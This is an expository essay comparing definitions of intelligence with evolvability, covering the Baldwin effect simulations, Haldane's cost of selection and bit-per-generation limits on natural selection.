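Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than intelligence as such. An AI qualifies if it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Ten abilities contribute up to 10% each:

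- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics;
- on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed;
- long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval;
- visual and auditory processing.

Storage means keeping new information from recent experience, such as a conversation from the day before or a user's preferences. A system without it can score 90% at most, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare the lack of it to amnesia. They don't accept a very long context as a substitute, and suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights as one solution. Written notes, like those of the customer-service agent at the simulated bank, are a borderline case. The agent used its notes to carry lessons from one attempt to the next, which is much of what the storage tests require, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard relying on searches of external documents as a workaround.

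The list does not include reproduction or self-improvement. The paper separately defines "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely and defend its existence, and "recursive AI", which can do all the research needed to create markedly better AI. According to the paper, either could arrive before or after AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the precision of the human standard but notes that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the standard itself, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. They recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total, because a high total can hide a complete failure in one ability.

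All four definitions require some form of learning, but none requires evolution. They differ in what has to change and for how long.

| Definition | Change during use | Lasting memory | Descent with modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals in many environments | Behaviour must adjust, but the underlying rule can stay fixed | Only within one environment | Not required |
| Acquiring skills efficiently | Required while learning a task | Not required between tasks | Not required |
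| Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | Required | Some, of unspecified duration | Not required |
| Matching a human profile | Required for a full score | Required for a full score | Not required |

### A table that holds every right answer

Suppose a test has 1,000 fixed questions, and a program scores 100% by looking up each answer in a table.

A table of a thousand unrelated answers does very badly on Legg and Hutter's measure, for the same reason as Deep Blue. The one environment in which it excels takes many bits to describe, so that environment has very little weight. But Legg and Hutter would count a much larger table as intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes Turing's conversation test by looking up every reply, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter respond that they don't care how a machine works if it can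 solve a huge range of problems. Nobody is likely to build such a table, because it would need a row for every possible history. With ten possible observations per turn, there are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of observations after 20 turns.

Chollet's formula gives the small table a score of zero. The table contains the entire solution from the start, so its priors are 1 and its generalization difficulty is 0. If the program had filled the table during training instead, the 1 would count as experience rather than priors, and the score would still be zero. Chollet discusses a similar case, a chatbot with a hand-written answer to every query, and concludes that the only intelligence involved is the engineer's.

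The table is not intelligent under Wang's definition either, because it has all the knowledge the test requires and never revises an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between solving a dataset and solving the task that the dataset illustrates, and advise examiners to rephrase their questions. The table would fail the rephrased questions. It would also fail the memory tests, because nobody can write the answer to "What did we discuss yesterday?" in advance.

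A frozen language model is like the table in that its stored numbers don't change, but it can answer many questions that nobody wrote down for it. That breadth is what matters to Legg and Hutter, while Chollet and Wang would also require the model to learn as it answers.

### Adaptive behaviour in plants and microbes

Some biologists define intelligence much more broadly. Trewavas (2026), in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, defines it as "adaptively variable behavior during the lifetime of the individual", where behaviour is adaptive if it improves the chance of survival. Under this definition, an amoeba is intelligent if it eats the cyst of a *Euglena*, a single-celled organism, but rejects a grain of sand of the same size. So is a *Polygonum* plant that grows far more root in dry soil and larger leaves in the shade.

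This usage applies to species without brains, whereas IQ tests apply to only one species, and it encourages biologists to look for learning and memory where few would expect them. Amoebae, for example, can learn associations. The disadvantage is that this usage gives inherited and learned responses the same name. The *Polygonum* plant's larger leaves are an example of plasticity, but selection among its ancestors could have produced the whole response without the plant learning anything.

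Trewavas's definition still excludes evolution, because it covers only what happens within an individual's lifetime. But the same article also states that "Life itself is intelligent" and treats the dominance of plants on Earth as a good measure of their intelligence. If evolutionary success is intelligence, every population that adapts successfully is intelligent by definition, and asking whether evolvability can exist without intelligence becomes pointless.

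Chollet notes that evolution, like markets and companies, can fit common definitions of intelligence, since it achieves something like goals in many environments. He thinks people withhold the word only because such systems are not human-like enough. That may be true, but the distinction is also useful, because "adaptive capacity" can cover everything that adjusts to new conditions, leaving "intelligence" for the narrower ability to solve problems.

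### Dennett's ladder

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), related evolution, learning and thought without treating them as the same thing. Dennett described four kinds of creature, all of which depend on producing options and testing them. They differ in what they test and how, as a poisonous mushroom illustrates:

- **Darwinian creatures** inherit their behaviour. Those that eat the mushroom die, and those born with an aversion to it leave more descendants.
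- **Skinnerian creatures**, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions and repeat those that bring rewards. One that gets ill avoids the mushroom afterwards, provided that it survives the first bite.
- **Popperian creatures**, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out actions in an inner model of the world. One that sees a dead animal beside the mushroom may foresee the danger.
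- **Gregorian creatures**, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools for thinking that they get from their culture, such as words. One of them can read a guide to mushrooms.

A numerical example from Legg and Hutter illustrates the difference between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over two turns, climbing and sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will normally rest, while one that estimates the next two will climb.

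A purely Darwinian creature doesn't learn, so it would score low on Legg and Hutter's measure and would not count as intelligent under Chollet's or Wang's definition, though it may do very well where its ancestors evolved. Its lineage may still be highly evolvable. Individuals on the higher rungs have additional abilities, but these don't determine how readily their descendants will evolve.

Dennett's ladder describes living things, so even its Gregorian creatures have Darwinian ancestors. A language model gets words and mathematics from human writing but has no Darwinian ancestors. The order of the rungs may therefore reflect only how minds arose in nature, and machines may not have to follow it.

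## The argument that either can exist without the other

Dennett's Darwinian creatures may belong to a lineage that evolves readily, although none of them ever learns anything. This suggests a short argument that evolvability and intelligence are separable:

1. Some things can evolve but are not intelligent.
2. Some things are intelligent but cannot evolve.
3. Therefore, neither property is necessary for the other.

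The conclusion follows from the premises because one real counterexample refutes a claim of necessity, just as penguins show that a bird doesn't have to fly.

Two properties are separable if a thing can have either without the other, and orthogonal if knowing the degree of one doesn't help predict the degree of the other. Wealth and education are separable, since some rich people left school at fifteen and some people with doctorates are poor, but they are not orthogonal, because educated people are richer on average. One example in each direction is enough to show that two properties are separable. Orthogonality is a claim about a whole group of things, so it could hold among machines and fail among animals.

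Philosophers of AI also discuss the "orthogonality thesis", which Nick Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only goal. That thesis is about intelligence and goals, and it could be false even if evolvability and intelligence were unrelated.

### Viruses and bacteria

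*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, uses rabies to argue that an organism can harm or manipulate another without superior intelligence. The rabies virus has only five genes. It travels along the nerves to the brain, and many infected animals become aggressive and bite while their saliva carries the virus. The virus doesn't need a plan to do this, because variants whose hosts spread them more effectively presumably left more copies. Karsten Hueffer and colleagues found in 2017 that injecting a short piece of the virus's outer protein into the brains of mice made the mice more active, so part of the effect may be simple chemistry.

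HIV, which evolves drug resistance without a nervous system, supports the premise equally well.

Bacteria are a less clear case. They sense chemicals and adjust their swimming in response, which would make them intelligent under a definition as broad as Trewavas's. Some single-celled organisms can learn a little. *Stentor coeruleus*, for example, habituates, meaning that it gradually stops reacting to a repeated stimulus (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023, *Transitions in cognitive evolution*).

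However, bacteria can evolve without using any such ability, as Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed in 1943. They grew many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, then exposed every culture to a virus that kills bacteria. If the bacteria became resistant in response to the virus, all the cultures should contain similar numbers of survivors. If resistance came from chance mutations before exposure, most cultures should contain few survivors or none, but a culture in which a mutation occurred early should contain many. In one series of 20 cultures, 11 had no survivors and one had 107. Most survivors had evidently inherited their resistance from ancestors that had never been exposed to the virus.

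### People, Shakers and the patient H.M.

An individual person is intelligent without being able to evolve. People learn and change their minds, but only populations and lineages evolve. A person's antibody-producing cells do evolve, but they don't do the person's thinking.

This example can look like a trick, because if evolvability belongs to populations and intelligence to individuals, no individual has both. A fairer test is whether a whole group of intelligent individuals could lack evolvability. The Shakers, an American religious community, are celibate and have kept going by recruiting and adopting. They are as intelligent as other people, but natural selection cannot change the community's genes, because its members have no children. (Shaker customs can still evolve, since members pass them on.) Similarly, if everyone on Earth became sterile tomorrow, humanity would lose its genetic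 evolvability at once but would go on solving problems for decades.

The case of the patient H.M. concerns learning rather than evolution, though it may seem to be a further example. In 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville treated his severe epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could no longer form new conscious memories. He could keep a number in mind while he attended to it, but lost it when something distracted him. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, slightly higher than the 104 he had scored before the operation.

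H.M. could still learn some skills. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer and fewer mistakes over three days of practice, although he didn't remember having done the task before. The case therefore separates problem solving from lasting conscious memory, but not from all learning, and H.M. also had 27 years of earlier learning to draw on. It shows nothing about evolution, because he was no more able to evolve before the operation than after it. Comparisons between H.M. and AI models with frozen weights show nothing about evolution either.

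Some researchers see evolution at work inside the brain. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, point out that a developing brain produces too many connections and then prunes the weaker ones. They describe this as variation and selection, and argue that such mechanisms underpin intelligence. But pruning doesn't meet Lewontin's condition of heredity, because a surviving connection doesn't produce new connections resembling it. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry and others have proposed that brains might also copy patterns of connections. If they are right, human thought would depend on a kind of evolution, and the premise would need a different example.

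### How learning can speed up evolution

Even if evolvability and intelligence can exist separately, one may affect the other. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could guide evolution without Lamarckian inheritance. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour are more likely to survive and reproduce. Over generations, selection then favours those that need to learn less of it, until the behaviour is innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

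Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated the idea with a deliberately extreme simulation. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, give its settings in full:

1. Each of 1,000 organisms has 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small neural network. A gene can be right, wrong or undecided. At the start, about a quarter of the genes are right, a quarter wrong and half undecided.
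2. The network is useful only if all 20 connections are right. Having 19 right is worth no more than having none.
3. Each organism gets up to 1,000 trials in its lifetime. In each trial it sets its undecided connections at random. If it finds the right combination, it recognises it and stops.
4. Fitness is 1 + 19 × (the share of trials still left). An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, one that succeeds halfway through has 10.5, and one born with every connection right has 20.
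5. The program picks parents in proportion to their fitness. Each child takes the first part of its genome from one parent and the rest from the other. It inherits genes but nothing that its parents learned, and there is no mutation.

An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed. At the start, only about 3 in 1,000 have no wrong genes (0.75<sup>20</sup>). These typically have about 13 undecided genes, which gives them a 1 in 8,192 chance of success in each trial, or about 11% over a lifetime. With ten undecided genes, the lifetime chance rises to 62%. An organism therefore gains from each additional right gene, long before it has all 20. Without learning, only one genotype in about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) succeeds, and near misses have no advantage. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack, and say that learning is like having someone tell you when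 you are getting close.

Evolution without learning never solved the problem in their runs. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that, with learning, the wrong genes vanish within about 20 generations, and the remaining genes are about 55% right and 45% undecided. The undecided genes persist because by then they barely reduce fitness. An organism with three of them needs eight trials on average, so its fitness is 19.85 instead of 20.

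Twenty generations amount to only 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million possible networks, but together those organisms can make up to 20 million trials. In this simulation, learning moved the guessing from births to lifetimes without reducing the amount of it. As Hinton and Nowlan point out, a learning trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism.

Later work has partly confirmed and partly corrected their result. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that the original runs showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, whereas the Baldwin effect requires the learned network to become innate throughout the population. When they continued the simulation until all the organisms were genetically identical, the network became innate in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimate the chance of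 this without learning at about 1 in 10 million.

That huge advantage depends on the starting population. Santos and colleagues ran the simulation without learning, but with half the genes right at the start instead of a quarter. The right genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs, each time in fewer than 150 generations. A mating with a random partner preserves the right genotype about once in 19 times, and its high fitness gives it about 20 matings, which is just enough for it to spread. Hinton and Nowlan had believed that mating would break it up too quickly for that. Fontanari and Santos also found that learning lowers the odds of success when undecided genes are rare at the start.

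None of this undermines separability, because the simulated organisms learn by blind guessing, which hardly counts as intelligence, and other mechanisms can produce a similar benefit. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation among organisms that had only right and wrong genes. A group of four succeeded if each of the 20 genes was right in at least one member. The average number of right genes rose rapidly from 6 to 16, whereas without cooperation the population never found the solution. Learning and cooperation both helped by making an incomplete set of right genes useful.

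However, the simulations count against orthogonality, since they show that a population's ability to learn can affect how well it evolves. *Facilitation of Evolution by Plasticity Scales with Phenotypic Complexity* describes the same kind of effect in a more elaborate model. Over 25,000 generations, populations of 500 organisms that could learn evolved many more complex systems than populations that could not.

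### How learning can slow evolution down

Suppose some finches are born knowing how to open a certain seed and others need an hour to learn it. By the end of the day they have all eaten almost equally well, so learning has masked the genetic difference and left selection very little to act on.

Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, offer a way to predict which effect will be stronger. Learning changes how fitness depends on genotype, and this determines the strength of selection. What matters is the ratio between two fitnesses, not the difference. Suppose a better genotype and a worse one have fitnesses of 2 and 1 without learning, and the better one starts at 10% of the population. The time it needs to reach half the population then depends on which of the two gains more from learning:

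| Effect of learning | Fitness of better genotype | Fitness of worse genotype | Ratio | Generations to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Helps the better genotype more | 4 | 1.2 | 3.33 | 1.8 |
| Helps both by the same amount | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Helps the worse genotype more | 2.1 | 2 | 1.05 | 45 |

Learning slows evolution when it adds the same amount to everyone's fitness, and nearly stops it when it mostly helps the less fit. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, however, learning helped the better genotypes more, because organisms with wrong genes gained nothing from learning and those with few undecided genes succeeded early.

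The effect of plasticity on evolution also depends on the shape of the fitness landscape and the penalty that plasticity carries. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes earlier work in which plasticity slows evolution on a smooth, bell-shaped peak but can speed it up on a peak with steeper sides. *Phenotypic Plasticity and Selection*, a review, reports that plasticity slowed evolution in most of one researcher's simulations. When the penalty was small, plasticity protected poorer variants from elimination, and when it was large, plasticity brought no significant advantage.

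Learning can help a population evolve at first and hinder it later. In *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014), strong learning initially sped up the search for the best genotype but later kept the population from reaching it, because organisms with various imperfect genotypes could all learn the best behaviour. Weaker learning reduced this problem, and switching learning off late in the run removed it. Similarly, Fontanari and Santos found that 1,000 trials made learning too easy in Hinton and Nowlan's set-up. The learned network was most likely to become innate when organisms had about 250 trials.

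Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, asked which parts of a learned behaviour become innate. In their simulations, selection mainly fixed the parts that were hard to learn, important to fitness or necessary for other parts. When individuals could also learn from one another, which made common skills easier to acquire, this genetic change slowed or even reversed. Some of these results also appeared in an experiment with human learners. If the results hold more generally, a species with a rich culture may adapt very well while its genes change less than they otherwise would.

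There is also evidence from live animals. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, studied how learning affected the evolution of fruit flies' preferences about where to lay eggs. Kawecki's later review, *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, describes this experiment as the first direct evidence that learning can accelerate genetic evolution in some circumstances and slow it in others. So knowing that a species learns well isn't enough to predict whether it will evolve faster or slower.

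### Large brains and rates of evolution

Learning may also lead animals into situations where new mutations become useful. When tits in Britain learned to open milk bottles, they gained a new food, and any mutation that helped them feed on it would have been an advantage. Jeff Wyles, Joseph Kunkel and Allan Wilson argued in 1983 that behaviour drives anatomical evolution in this way. They thought this explained why lineages with large brains for their body size, such as songbirds and humans, had changed shape unusually fast.

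In *Larger brains spur species diversification in birds* (2019), Ferran Sayol and colleagues compared more than 1,900 bird species and found that lineages with relatively large brains had diversified faster, mainly because they formed new species more often. Daniel Sol and colleagues found in 2008 that mammal species with larger brains were more likely to establish themselves where people had introduced them.

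Large brains also have disadvantages. In a 2016 study of 474 mammal species, Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that larger brains go with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, and that these traits make a species more vulnerable to extinction. Selection also acts more slowly in species that reproduce slowly. HIV goes through more than 4,500 generations in the 25 years of one human generation.

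Small populations produce few useful mutations. Suppose a species of great ape has 100,000 members and would benefit from changing one specific letter of its DNA to another specific letter. At the human mutation rate, each letter has a chance of about 12 in a billion of mutating per generation, and it can change into any of three others. Since each animal has two copies of the genome, the useful mutation would arise about once in 1,250 generations, or roughly 30,000 years, and it could easily disappear again by chance. In a single patient with HIV, a specific mutation like this arises in the virus within a day.

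These findings are compatible because the number of new species does not directly measure how readily a population produces useful mutations. A bird lineage may split often because clever birds colonise new islands, where the separated populations diverge. Intelligence would then increase diversity without making any single population more evolvable. Large-brained birds may also diversify faster than other birds while evolving far more slowly than bacteria.

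Barron and colleagues connect brains to evolvability more strongly, arguing that a few changes in the organisation of nervous systems made new kinds of cognition evolvable. In a flatworm's brain, information flows mostly in one direction, from the senses to the muscles. An insect's brain has many loops, so a signal can keep circulating after the stimulus has gone. This makes new types of working memory possible, and with them the ability to learn about events separated in time. Selection may have favoured the loops for some immediate benefit, such as efficiency, and later generations could then evolve abilities that earlier ones could not. On this account, a brain's organisation affects which cognitive abilities its lineage can evolve next. The account does not cover other traits, such as resistance to disease.

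### The claim that evolution is itself a learner

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that the resemblance between evolution and learning is more than a metaphor. If evolution learns, a virus population may be intelligent even if no single virus is.

Part of the case for this view is mathematical. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how strongly it predicted the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Selection does the same with each variant's share of the population and its fitness. In the earlier example, type A bacteria were 1.5 times as fit as type B, and their share rose from 10% to 14.3% in one generation. A detective who gives a suspect a 10% probability of guilt, then finds evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty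 as if innocent, should also arrive at 14.3%. Another part of the case is the equivalence between evolving gene networks and neural networks, on which Kounios and colleagues also rely.

These equivalences are good evidence that evolution can learn, but they don't show that everything that evolves is intelligent, because learning can be extremely simple. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021) studies organisms that adjust their behaviour using only a record of what their ancestors did. Suppose each organism picks one of two lifestyles at random, and one lifestyle leaves three offspring while the other leaves one. The survivors' records will show the better lifestyle about 75% of the time. If the survivors adopt it at that frequency, the next round of records will show it about 90% of the time, and the round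 after that about 96%.

This rule speeds up evolution, and the researchers prove that it moves behaviour in the direction that most increases the population's fitness. Yet the organisms in the model don't sense their environment or communicate with one another. They only imitate their ancestors, who are a favourable sample because their descendants survived.

One evolvable thing that is not intelligent is enough to show that evolvability can exist without intelligence. This is true even if evolution as a whole fits some common definitions of intelligence, as Chollet noted it may. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes evolved to copy itself faster in a particular mixture, and it could do nothing else. A definition of intelligence broad enough to include that RNA would make the first premise false, but a person would still be intelligent without being able to evolve.

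The biologist Michael Levin claims instead that evolution works on cells that already solve problems. His group disturbed the development of tadpoles so that their eyes, jaws and nostrils were in the wrong places. As the animals matured, these organs moved along unusual paths, and many of the tadpoles became largely normal frogs. If cells can correct errors like this, a mutation that misplaces an eye doesn't have to ruin the animal, and it can spread if it is beneficial elsewhere in the body.

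This would make animals more evolvable, but it can also hide genetic differences, as learning does. In a simulation that Levin published with Lakshwin Shreesha in 2023, cells could rearrange themselves during development. Selection tended to improve this ability rather than the genes that gave the cells their original order. Whether such abilities count as intelligence depends partly on how the word is defined, but the answer doesn't affect the example of Spiegelman's RNA, which evolved without any cells.

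### Where intelligence came from

All intelligence before computers came from evolution, and computers came from people. This history explains where intelligence came from, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs evolution to keep working. An adult bird, for example, came from an egg but can fly without the shell.

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, provide an example with neural networks. Their program trained each network in a population by gradient descent and measured its performance. It then copied the best performers' pre-training weights with small random changes, so nothing learned was inherited. One task was to match items such as plants and animals with their attributes. After 4,000 generations, the networks were still no better at this task before training, but they needed only 148 passes through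 the data to master it, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

The evolved networks learned quickly because of evolution, but evolution had ended before the final training began. An engineer who copied their starting weights exactly would get networks that learned just as quickly. The networks that had not evolved also mastered the task, but took longer. The reduction in training time is smaller than it looks, because each of the 4,000 generations also included training.

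In one sense, intelligence in nature still depends on selection. Harmful mutations accumulate unless selection removes them, which is one reason fish in dark caves have lost their eyes. A species would probably lose its intelligence in a similar way if intelligence stopped affecting how many offspring its members left. This would take many generations, and it would not affect anyone already born or any system that makes exact copies of itself.

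The history of intelligence might still support a different claim, that only evolution can produce intelligence and that machines that never evolved must therefore lack it. The argument for separability does not depend on whether this is true, because individual people are intelligent but cannot evolve, even though their ancestors did.

### Separable but not orthogonal

Both premises are true if intelligence means the ability to solve a wide range of problems. The premise about viruses depends on that definition, but the one about people is true under almost any.

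Intelligence and evolvability are not orthogonal, at least among living things. A highly intelligent species very probably reproduces more slowly than bacteria and has a much smaller population, and therefore adapts more slowly. Among birds, however, larger brains are associated with more formation of new species. Learning can also speed up or slow down evolution. Intelligence and evolvability would be orthogonal only if all these influences cancelled out exactly, and there is no reason to expect that.

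The correlation in nature is a poor guide to machines because its main causes don't apply to them. Large brains take years to grow, so intelligent animals have few offspring and long generations. Copying a capable AI model takes about as long as copying an incapable one of the same size. A developer can make a million variants of the capable model or forbid anyone to copy it.

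## How fast natural selection can work

Natural selection acts only through differences in survival and reproduction. These differences are limited because parents can have only so many offspring, and a population shrinks if too many of them die. Only a limited number of deaths and missed births can therefore contribute to adaptation in each generation. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1957 how much adaptation this limit allows, and others have since recalculated it in several ways. Their estimates of how much new genetic information the human lineage could have gained since it split from that of chimpanzees range from a few hundred bytes to many megabytes.

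Selection also needs variation to act on. García-Pintos (2024), in *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits*, proves that selection cannot change a trait's average faster than the trait's standard deviation multiplied by the standard deviation of fitness. Suppose beak size in a finch population has a standard deviation of 1 mm, and relative fitness has a standard deviation of 0.2. Selection can then shift the average beak size by at most 0.2 mm per generation. It reaches that limit only if fitness rises linearly with beak size and offspring closely resemble their parents. If the trait is fitness itself, average fitness rises at exactly the limit, which equals the variance in fitness. This is the "fundamental theorem" that Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

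Mutation can speed up or slow down a trait's change under selection. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2023) calculates the contributions of selection and mutation separately. The trait's actual speed of change differs from the speed due to selection alone by at most an amount set by mutation.

These bounds apply to a single moment. They can't be used to calculate how much a population can change over thousands of generations, because selection uses up the variation it acts on. Haldane studied this longer-term change by counting the deaths that selection requires.

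### Haldane's cost of selection

Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, reconstruct Haldane's argument for a population of N organisms that each carry one copy of every gene. A better version of one gene has frequency *p*, and organisms without it have an extra chance *s* of dying before they reproduce.

1. In each generation, *s*(1 − *p*)N organisms die because they lack the better version. Haldane called these selective deaths.
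2. The deaths raise *p* by about *sp*(1 − *p*).
3. Dividing the deaths by the rise shows that each small increase in *p* costs N/*p* deaths per unit of increase.
4. Adding this up from the starting frequency *p*<sub>0</sub> until nearly everyone has the better version gives N × ln(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>) deaths.

The total number of deaths doesn't depend on the advantage *s*, because a tenfold stronger advantage causes ten times as many deaths per generation but spreads the better version in a tenth of the time. As James Crow wrote in the foreword to *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990), the total depends mainly on how common the better version is at the start.

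If a favored version of a gene starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, replacing the other version throughout a population of N organisms (a substitution) requires a total of 9.2N selective deaths when each organism has one copy of the gene. The total is 18.4N when each has two copies and one better copy gives half the benefit. Haldane used 30N as a cautious general figure. He assumed that selective deaths could remove at most about 10% of a population per generation in the long run, so substitutions would occur on average once every 300 generations (30 divided by 0.1). A single substitution may take thousands of generations, with many others under way at the same time.

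The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The better version is rare at first, because it was slightly harmful until the environment changed.
- Each gene affects survival independently, so the costs of different substitutions add up.
- An organism with all the better versions exists, and Haldane can use it as the standard of comparison.
- Selection can't claim more than a tenth of the population per generation.

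By the late 1960s, comparisons of proteins suggested that species had accumulated substitutions much faster than this. Biologists called the conflict "Haldane's dilemma". The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most substitutions are neutral and spread by chance, in which case they require no selective deaths.

### How much of the 300-generation limit survives

Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution* (1969), report the mathematician William Feller's objection that Haldane's calculation ignored changes in population size, so the true cost might be much lower. In 1970, Warren Ewens objected to measuring against an ideal organism with all the better gene versions, because no organism is likely to have them all when many genes are changing at once. The fittest member of a population of a million will be only about 4.9 standard deviations above the average in fitness. If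 that member is the standard and each gene gives a 1% advantage, the same 10% cap allows a substitution about every 20 generations.

John Maynard Smith argued in 1968 that one death can count towards several substitutions if selection removes the organisms that lack many of the better versions of genes. Matheson and colleagues point out that he also assumed the survivors could always produce enough young to refill the population, so it is unclear which assumption his conclusion depends on.

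In 1971 Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein independently derived a limit that doesn't assume an ideal organism. If each adult leaves *k* offspring that would survive without selection, the minimum spacing between substitutions is ln(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>)/ln *k* generations. With *p*<sub>0</sub> at 1 in 10,000, the minimum is 97 generations when *k* is 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, and 13 generations when *k* is 2. The limit therefore depends heavily on *k*, and Haldane had based his 10% on very little data.

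Matheson and colleagues estimated the share of deaths that were selective in an existing experiment with thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed. They counted a death as selective if the plant would have survived had it belonged to the best genotype in that environment. The experiment included 517 genotypes and eight environments, which combined two locations, two levels of water and two planting densities. The share ranged from 8.5% to 95% and was highest in a dry, crowded setting in Madrid.

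This is good evidence against a universal cap of 10%, but it probably overstates what is normal. The plants grew in pots, and the genotypes came from many places, so they differed more than neighbours in a field would. Thale cress also produces far more offspring than a mammal does. Matheson and colleagues call the study a proof of principle and add that no general formula exists when selection acts at more than one stage of life. For example, the death of an adult tree reduces the supply of seeds but also opens a gap in which a sapling can grow. Haldane's argument that substitutions require deaths is sound, but his figure of 300 generations is not universal.

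### One bit per generation

Substitutions are an awkward unit for measuring what selection has achieved, because one may alter eye colour and another an essential enzyme. Kimura therefore measured how improbable selection's results would be without selection. A neutral gene variant at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over the population. If selection makes a variant at that frequency practically certain to take over, it has contributed log<sub>2</sub>(10,000), or 13.3 bits, of information.

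In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura showed that genetic information accumulates in proportion to the substitution load. His standard value for that load, 0.199, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. From this he estimated that animals had gained about 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian, which he dated to 500 million years ago.

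Nei and Felsenstein's formula leads to the same kind of limit. If *k* is 2, a substitution that yields 13.3 bits takes at least 13.3 generations, so the rate is at most one bit per generation. More generally, the limit is log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits per generation, which is one bit if selection can remove half of the young and three bits if it can remove seven-eighths.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit that he first published in 1995. If couples have *m* offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log<sub>2</sub>(*m*/2) bits per generation in the long run, so four offspring allow one bit and sixteen allow three. Worden counts information in the body and behaviour rather than in the DNA. For example, a species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed. The limit covers all the species' traits together, so the brain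 gets only part of the gain. Worden concludes that the new design information in the human brain from the past two million years must be tiny compared with what mammalian brains already contained. At one bit per generation and 25 years a generation, the whole body would gain 10 kilobytes in that time.

### MacKay's model of sexual populations

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome consists of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed.

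Suppose G is 10,000 and all the bits start out random. Genomes then have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 40. It also narrows the spread, but mating mixes the survivors' genomes and restores much of the spread, so the next round of selection can produce a similar gain. The gain per generation grows with the square root of G, so it would be thousands of bits for a genome of 100 million bits. MacKay's populations gained only about one bit per generation without mixing.

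Discarding half a population can produce 40 good bits, even though it amounts to a single yes-or-no choice. Wei Dai, a programmer, explained this with a comparison in the comments on AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). A student who knows none of the answers takes a true-or-false test with 10,000 questions, and a friend who has seen the key can send only one bit. The friend should reveal whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer. If the student then gives that answer to every question, the expected score rises from 5,000 to about 5,040. One bit of information has produced about 40 extra correct answers, so a correct answer is not the same thing as a bit of information.

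This resolves the paradox for the first generation but not for the whole process. A student who ends up with all 10,000 answers right must have received 10,000 bits. MacKay's population does the same in a few hundred generations, so it must gain far more than one bit per generation.

Worden's main objection is that fitness is at the very least a product of many factors, not a sum. Cells get energy from chains of chemical reactions, and if one enzyme in the chain fails, good versions of the others can't make up for it. Similarly, he argues, a complex organ such as the eye fails if a single essential part is wrong.

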